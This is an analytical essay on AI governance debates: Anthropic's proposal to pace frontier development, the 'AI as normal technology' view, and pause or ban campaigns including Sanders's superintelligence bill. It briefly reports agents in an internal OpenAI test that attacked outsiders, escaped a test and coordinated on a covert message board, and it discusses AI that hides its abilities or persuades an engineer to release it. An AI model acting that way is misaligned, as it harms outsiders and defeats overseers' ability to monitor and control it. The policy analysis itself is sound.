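If every generation of models must wait 60 to 90 days before working on its successor, the feedback loop can produce at most about four to six generations a year, however fast AI research becomes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that a self-improving series would need six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to reach the capabilities that concern him. Six such waits add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the low end of the year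 or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The true delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working during the waits.

Häggström criticizes the much shorter wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own. Each wait lasts 14 days, so six add up to 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair to Anthropic's experiment but less fair to the proposed law, which would hold each model back four to six times as long.

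The premise that good choices can make the risks very small has less support. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it could not. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that promise is hard to rely on without some account of what would change its mind.

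### What employees and rivals agreed to

In late July, about six weeks before Amodei's September essay, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because the letter came first, Amodei cannot have devised the demand for pacing to suit his company's schedule.

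Other executives answered him quickly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This moved Altman back towards OpenAI's 2023 position on slowing down. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Outlook India).

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters of a slowdown, while Outlook India says that the company is not endorsing one. Both may be right, since an executive can welcome an idea that his company does not follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

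These endorsements committed their supporters to little, because none of them named a rate of progress. Supporters also disagree about what to slow down. A column in Observer, *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), takes pacing to mean more checks before release while development continues at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that holding back releases is not pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the companies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that "no one knows what that means" and that policymakers may adopt a bad version if nobody works out a good one.

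Meta's leaders differed more in how they described the risk than in what they asked for. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and that humanity's actions over the next year would matter greatly. Common Dreams quotes his call for "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Wang proposed almost no policy in response to the fear of self-improving AI that led Amodei to propose a detailed law.

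### Who benefits from a slower race

Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to an industry that regulates itself (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers matched the salaries of Anthropic's staff, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking, but if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

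Karpf understates how much regulation Amodei already wanted. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes him in September calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. In November he added that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A legal mandate would still leave open the question of who pays the evaluators. Bank examiners work for the supervisor, as The New Indian Express notes, whereas in Amodei's voluntary scheme the company being evaluated invites and contracts the evaluators. thezvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

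The timing is another reason for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the September essay appeared, and Karpf (2026) remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Some readers called the essay a marketing ploy. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed it for the offering, and he made his most demanding proposals after the shares had begun trading. Still, executives of a listed company have to consider its share price. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, says that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the November news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the slowdown to be expensive.

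The American Conservative objects more broadly that costly rules would shut out new companies and leave a cartel of established ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, agrees, and adds that Amodei has no plan for overseeing the regulators. The November proposal would spare most start-ups because it covers only companies at or near the frontier, but it would still burden the rare challenger about to catch up. Even Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

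That phrase fits both explanations of his motives. A market leader protecting its position would ask for a rule that bound everyone, and so would a worried one that feared falling behind if it acted alone. Burdens that a company accepts before its rivals do are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes his company's measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if they became too burdensome.

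As an alternative to new rules, the investor David Sacks argues that the leading companies can slow down without permission, and that legal liability already makes misaligned AI costly for them. Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, but a court could not undo a large enough disaster. Customers' choices also do nothing to protect outsiders, such as those the July agents attacked. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation.

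### China and the problem of checking

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The first part of this charge is largely correct, since Amodei openly says he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But he asked for tighter control of the chip supply in 2023, long before he supported a slowdown, so his support for a slowdown is unlikely to be a cover for chip restrictions.

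American critics have the opposite worry, that pacing would give China the lead, and the best answers to them make Beijing's complaint harder to dismiss. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy or steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America can safely slow down because it has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If they are right, America could slow down without losing its lead, which would reassure Washington but give Beijing little reason to join.

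A column in The New Indian Express draws on a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the leader may pause while its rival sprints to catch up. The rival stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The columnist complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

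Any agreement would also need checking. Amodei's model for an international speed limit is SALT, the Cold War arms talks between America and the Soviet Union. SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside.

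## The "AI as normal technology" view

Pacing proposals would intervene inside AI companies while they develop models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor would mostly intervene later, when people put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they expect AI to transform society roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They use "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Because the view combines all three, it is hard to tell whether they based the policy on the prediction or the reverse.

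### From methods to social change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products on it. People and firms adopt the products, and eventually organisations, working habits and laws change to suit them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not cause an equally sudden change outside it.

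Narayanan and Kapoor are least sure about the limit on how fast AI methods improve, and their argument does not depend on it. They suggest that AI researchers cluster around popular ideas, as researchers did when they sidelined neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

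Products improve through real use, and they improve slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not safely make each round of testing much larger than the last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix a system's bugs.

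Adoption can look faster than it is. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Where errors endanger people, organisations have good reason to adopt AI slowly. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

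The last stage is the slowest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, writes that factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators without changing anything else, and this did not work. They took about 40 years to learn that they could rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, because electricity let them put power wherever they needed it. He expects AI to require a similar reorganisation, which he thinks has barely begun even in software engineering.

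Electrification shows that the last stage can take decades, but it is a single case, and the adoption figures are two years old. Technology writer Ramez Naam offers more recent evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress within a few years. The data cover four months at one company, but they support the claim that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is at work.

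Reliability may explain part of the gap. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can hand work to the first but not the second, and Narayanan found that common tests of agents did not distinguish them. His team measured models from three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

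### What "normal" leaves unpredictable

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI can be "normal" and still bring great surprises, though many readers took the word to rule them out. They think technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, which emerge from how people and technology interact. Their example is a forecast of the next five years that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published in 2021. It proved "eerily accurate" about the technology, but he has conceded that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

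AI companions and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage, surprised most observers. The widespread AI election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI's social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if one considers only the spread of today's capabilities.

"AI as Normal Technology" combines two framings. It accepts something like the trend framing for capabilities, but its view of social effects is closer to the black-swan framing. Unlike most people who warn of black swans, it expects a long series of surprises that society can mostly survive, and it does not organise policy around one decisive event.

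AI companions don't fit the idea of speed limits well, however. People could confide in a chatbot without anyone redesigning a workplace or changing a law, and the harms became visible within three years of ChatGPT's launch. The speed limits seem to protect hospitals and factories better than they protect private life. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their timetable is about economic transformation and high-stakes uses, but a chatbot that feeds someone's delusions is high-stakes for that person, whether or not an institution approved it.

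### The case against extinction probabilities

AI safety researchers often weigh policies by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause. If the loss is *L*, its probability is *p* and a policy that would prevent it costs *C*, then the policy is worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose the policy costs a fiftieth of the loss. It is then worth adopting only if the probability of the loss is above 2%, so an expert who puts the probability at 10% should support it and one who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, and they attribute this to the lack of any solid basis for the estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe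 have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their numbers are personal judgements. The cost *C* is also uncertain, and restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, but astronomers had measured it imprecisely, and further measurements resolved whether it would hit.

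The asteroid comparison is a good argument for research but a less convincing one for postponing restrictions. Astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and could observe the asteroid without making it more dangerous. No one knows whether or when an AI catastrophe will happen, and some of the most informative observations may be accidents. A policymaker who declines to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide how long to wait for better evidence, and waiting makes sense only if a catastrophe is unlikely to happen first.

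They also object to the policies as illegitimate, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection does not depend on any forecast. They think it was the main motive of many scholars who opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill.

There is some reason to suspect that the policy position came before the worldview. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, sceptics of catastrophic risk formed a camp in 2024, especially during the fight over that bill, and the essay setting out their shared worldview appeared the next year. But Narayanan and Kapoor think many people already held the view without spelling it out. They also had some evidence for slow adoption before they published the essay. In earlier research, they had examined about 50 uses of AI to predict individuals' behaviour,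 mostly in consequential decisions, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

### Resilience against non-proliferation

If AI's social effects are hard to foresee, a government can still prepare to limit damage without knowing what form it will take. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach, called *resilience*. They follow Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, liability applies afterwards, and resilience combines preparation with recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to establish before deployment.

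Much of what "AI as Normal Technology" recommends is uncontroversial, including early-warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, research funding, more technical expertise in government, and stronger institutions such as the free press. The paper favours policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, and most of these meet that standard.

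"AI as Normal Technology" opposes *non-proliferation*, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper argues that enforcement would have to become harsher over time because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. It also argues that concentration creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in an AI model shared by thousands of products could be just as useful to attackers.

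Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketer or a criminal, and usually nothing available to the model shows which. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would control access to dangerous materials and equipment. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, so they are useful even if AI adds little to the threat.

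The last part of the programme in "AI as Normal Technology" is riskier. The paper recommends open models, wide access for defenders and several competing regulators, though it acknowledges that these steps could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so open release fails the paper's own test that a policy should be harmless if its view of AI is wrong. Its supporters can reply that restrictions are also dangerous, since defenders would lose good tools while determined attackers trained their own models. Choosing between these dangers requires some estimate of how likely uncontrollable AI is, and the paper considers such estimates too poorly grounded to guide policy.

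The Hugging Face attack also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on use. In their guide, they wrote that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test attacked outsiders, though no customer had deployed them. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had reassured readers that a system would need to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and OpenAI's test was supposed to be one of those settings.

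The remedies in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay hold up better. They include monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege" (the security principle of giving a system only the access it needs), all of which are relevant to an agent that escapes from a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that giving a model tools and a task counts as deploying it. Their claim about risk would still hold under that definition, but it would become a reason to regulate what happens inside laboratories as well.

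### Self-improvement, from aside to exception

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor treated recursive self-improvement as a side issue. They accepted that it might speed up progress in AI methods without limit, but thought automation would more likely increase gradually. They said their argument would hold either way, because the main bottlenecks come after new methods are developed. Their September guide repeated the point that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

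Narayanan introduced an exception on 9 July 2026, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity made AI's future effects very different from its past ones, and gave self-improvement as a possible cause. He then explained why he was not very worried about it. A company that claimed to have achieved self-improvement might mean that its AI had tried many small adjustments and kept those that worked, which software has done for years, or, at the other extreme, that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide.

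Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that even a real success would not automatically produce humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence. AI is much better at tasks whose results it can check, such as making a program run faster, than at creative work that nobody knows how to score. Some delays have nothing to do with intelligence. A new medical treatment may need clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and a better AI researcher cannot run them inside a computer.

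In September, Narayanan commented in a Substack note on an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. He predicted no sudden change even as AI took over all the tasks that people can specify, because people would still do the loosely defined work between those tasks. He added that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

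Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. He warns that "full" self-improvement could remove it and calls that closed loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds".

The word "unless" makes the economic thesis harder to refute. If AI transformed the economy within three years, a defender could say that the discontinuity had arrived and that the framework had been right until then. Narayanan did not define a discontinuity in a way that would rule this out. But his prediction about Anthropic's chart can be tested more directly. The share of research that AI leads could approach 100% within a few years, and anyone could then check for the jump he says will not happen.

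His position on regulation has changed more. In 2025 he and Kapoor approved of regulators' focus on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. A rule against closed-loop self-improvement governs development, so it would apply even if the company never released a product. The bottlenecks that delay a cancer treatment don't help researchers understand the systems they are building. His shift looks like a real update because it gives up part of the earlier case for regulating use and brings him close to Amodei, whose proposed speed limit has the same target. It also follows his and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course. However, he doesn't present it as a change of mind or say what evidence led to it.

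*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, makes a similar distinction. The author supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, but worries that a broader fear of self-improvement will stigmatise the long-standing use of AI in AI research. The hardest part of writing such a rule is deciding how much oversight is enough. Narayanan asks for "enough touch points" between people and the process but doesn't define "enough".

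Evidence for deciding when to intervene is also hard to get. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. That finding is compatible with Narayanan's view, since he expects AI to do best on such tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty, but in this case a company was able to keep much of the relevant evidence private.

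### Two predictions about human limits

Testing most of the thesis would take decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that can be tested sooner. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both cases, they think people are already close to the limit of what is achievable and that chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

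In his keynote, Narayanan compares such tasks to predicting the exact weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible for any intelligence. The comparison shows that a limit can exist, but not that human forecasters have reached it.

The prediction is mainly about teams with tools, so an AI that beat most individual entrants in a forecasting tournament would not refute it. The questions would also have to be geopolitical, since an AI might do well on a mixed set because of questions on economic data or sport. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how much to allow for poor calibration, as when only half of the events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen. If an AI won mainly through better calibration, they could call its advantage minor. They would find it much harder to dismiss repeated wins over organised teams on geopolitical questions alone.

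Persuasion is harder to test because people disagree about what counts as self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study of dangerous capabilities in which AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so success is weak evidence that AI could get them to do something dangerous. By the same standard, an AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would show superhuman skill at persuasion without refuting the prediction. A more direct test would have AI and trained people each try to talk volunteers into accepting the smaller of two payments, with nothing they valued in return.

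The self-interest condition also makes the prediction less reassuring than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. But if an AI convinced an engineer that releasing it was the right thing to do, he might not feel that he was acting against his own interests. An AI could therefore be dangerously persuasive without ever persuading anyone to accept an obvious loss.

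### How much will change in the end

Some critics accept the slow timetable but expect a much larger transformation in the end. In a 2026 interview with Narayanan, the political scientist Yascha Mounk agrees about the speed but is unsure about the scale. He asks why new companies designed around AI could not eventually operate without the people existing companies still need.

Narayanan takes his evidence from software engineering, which he divides roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering a product for which someone is accountable. AI has mostly sped up the middle third. Even if it did that part instantly, a project would still take two-thirds as long as before, so engineers would work at most 1.5 times as fast. He says the number of employed software engineers is still growing. This is good evidence against the prediction that engineers would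 become obsolete once AI wrote most of the code. But the limit of 1.5 holds only while people do the other two-thirds, and Mounk is asking whether they always will.

In the keynote, Narayanan answered a version of this objection by saying that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He wants policy to prevent this, which may be the right goal, but his answer only gives a reason to stop such companies and does not show that anyone will. He and Kapoor also rely on markets and regulators to punish carelessness, as when the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

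They acknowledge that social media went differently, because its harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with its effects. If AI's harms are as hard to trace, much of the time that slow adoption gives governments could pass before they recognise the problem.

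## Advocates of a pause or ban

Advocates of a pause or ban don't expect governments to recognise the decisive problem in time, however slowly AI spreads. They argue that nobody can predict how AI will develop, when it will become dangerous or what a dangerous system will do. They also forecast, often very confidently, that people will lose control of AI, with disastrous results, if developers keep going. The first claim, which is close to the black-swan framing, seems to conflict with this forecast.

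### The letter, the book and the statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists backed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

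The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" relies mainly on unpredictability. It objects to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that developers neither planned nor understand. It presents the outcome as a question, asking whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", in a passage reprinted in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

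Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that some things about the future are easy to predict and others impossible, and that a good forecaster knows which is which. They think nobody can say when a superintelligence will arrive, who will build it or how it would kill people, but they consider it easy to predict that humanity would lose. Their prediction is limited to a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding, a condition the title leaves out.

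Signing FLI's October 2025 statement requires less agreement about how AI development will turn out. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, though he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at only 10–20%, as Common Dreams reports. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, puts the chance of losing control in an unfettered race "way above 50%" some time in the next few decades, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

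MIRI wants governments to halt the AI race by treaty. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used for training, track AI chips and prohibit some research.

### From an unknown path to a known end

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has four main premises:

1. Developers train an AI rather than design it, so they neither choose nor fully understand the goals it ends up with.
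2. Only a small share of those possible goals would lead a superintelligence to keep people alive and free.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, by means that people cannot foresee.

If all four are true, building a superintelligence ends in disaster, whatever happens along the way. To see when this kind of reasoning works, let *D* be the disaster and add up its probability over every path that AI development could take:

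*P*(*D*) = Σ *P*(path *i*) × *P*(*D* | path *i*)

If the disaster has a 95% chance on every path the world might take, the overall chance is 95%, even if no one knows which path that will be. If it has a 95% chance on half of the paths and a 10% chance on the rest, and all paths are equally likely, the overall chance falls to 52.5%, and a forecaster has to know the path to make a better estimate. A forecaster can therefore be confident about the outcome without knowing the path, but only if nearly all paths lead to the same outcome.

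People can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Someone watching a beginner play a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves (anyone who could would be about as good at chess), but can safely predict who will win. In other cases, not knowing the steps makes the outcome unpredictable too. Parents can't foresee the friends, teachers and accidents that will shape their daughter, so they can't say whether she will share their politics at forty.

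The fourth premise resembles the chess game, provided the superintelligence's advantage is large enough. A grandmaster who starts without most of their pieces can lose to a beginner, and an AI would start without factories, power stations or hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think such outside limits would continue to constrain an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could get around them by persuading, paying or deceiving people.

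The second premise is more like predicting how a child will turn out. If training gives an AI goals that nobody can predict, it's hard to be sure that those goals will be deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. An observer of early humans could not have predicted the pill, but might have guessed that humans would not want exactly what selection had favoured.

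Human evolution is good evidence that training can produce goals other than the intended ones, but weaker evidence that the result would be lethal. People use contraception, but most still love their children, which selection also favoured. The main question is how close an AI's goals must be to the intended ones for humanity to survive, and the unpredictability of training doesn't settle that either way.

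Many supporters of a ban don't need to show that catastrophe is likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the same bill for different reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that we shouldn't be playing such games, an argument that does not depend on Scholz's prediction.

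### Why they would stop before a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money than the last, but the top rung sets off an explosion that kills everyone. Nobody knows how many rungs there are, so a climber can't plan to stop one rung below the top.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fatal step is equally likely to be any of the next ten generations of models. The first has a 10% chance of being fatal. If five pass safely, the sixth has a 20% chance, because only five candidates remain. Under this assumption, each safe generation adds to the companies' safety record but makes the next one more likely to be fatal.

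The example assumes that one of the ten must be fatal. Someone who sees a 50% chance that none of them is would put the risk at 5% for the first generation and about 7% for the sixth. After five safe generations, that person's estimate that a fatal step exists would fall from 50% to 33%. A safe record should therefore reassure someone who is unsure whether the danger exists, but not someone who is already certain of it.

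Other proposals call for intervention only after evidence that a threshold has been reached. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first specifying the level of automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, then pushing any company that exceeds it to move resources towards safer work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model that the government deems too dangerous.

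Both plans assume that officials can recognise the danger and still have time to act. Pause advocates think that a capable enough system might hide its abilities until it no longer needs to. Yudkowsky and Soares add that safety methods tested on systems too weak to kill everyone would have to work the first time they were used on a system that could.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a covert message board, which supports the worry about concealment. But the attack was also a warning that came while people could still respond, so it counts against the claim that the first clear sign of danger will be the catastrophe itself.

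### How the argument entered Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his first bill on the subject, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The sponsors quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and they rely on executives' confident predictions to describe the scale of the change. The findings in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sanders's office, cite Demis Hassabis's prediction that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial one.

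In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders calling it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next. He also compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." Braking at once makes more sense when the driver knows the cliff is there but can't see how far away it is. With the distance in view, the driver might safely slow down gradually, which is roughly what advocates of pacing propose.

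The table lists the main provisions, based on Roll Call, Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), and TRT Haber's Turkish report *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*.

| Provision | When it applies | Claim it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | A system exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or is able to destroy or disempower humanity | The end is predictable |
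| Pause on advanced AI | At once, for systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place | The path is unpredictable |
| Charters and approval | After the pause, when a company plans, builds or releases advanced AI | The path is unpredictable, so officials check each step |
| "Precursor characteristics" | A system can help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, modify itself or greatly speed up AI research | Some signs of danger do come early |

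The 10²⁵ figure comes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

The second half of the bill's definition of superintelligence combines the camp's two claims by naming the outcome and leaving open how it would come about. According to TRT Haber, the campaign group ControlAI praised the sponsors because the bill targets AI able to overcome the federal government but doesn't specify in advance how such a system would work.

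But a developer can't easily tell whether a model fits the description. No one can safely and directly test whether a system is able to destroy humanity, and if capabilities are as unpredictable as the sponsors believe, the developer won't know before training either. With 20 years in prison at stake, the only safe course is to avoid building anything that might come close to fitting the description. Supporters would probably say the law is meant to have that effect. Caleb Max, who heads a business-friendly AI group, told reporters that the penalties were ill-defined and probably unconstitutional.

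The sponsors also narrowed the first half of the definition during September. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office required only that a system "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprints as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires it to exceed human performance across most of them. This threshold is still lower than the one in FLI's petition, where superintelligence significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

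Casar said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), and its list of precursors reflects that aim. Roll Call describes the bill as banning systems that show these traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. This difference matters because current models can already deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The press release supports this objection on at least one point, saying that models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

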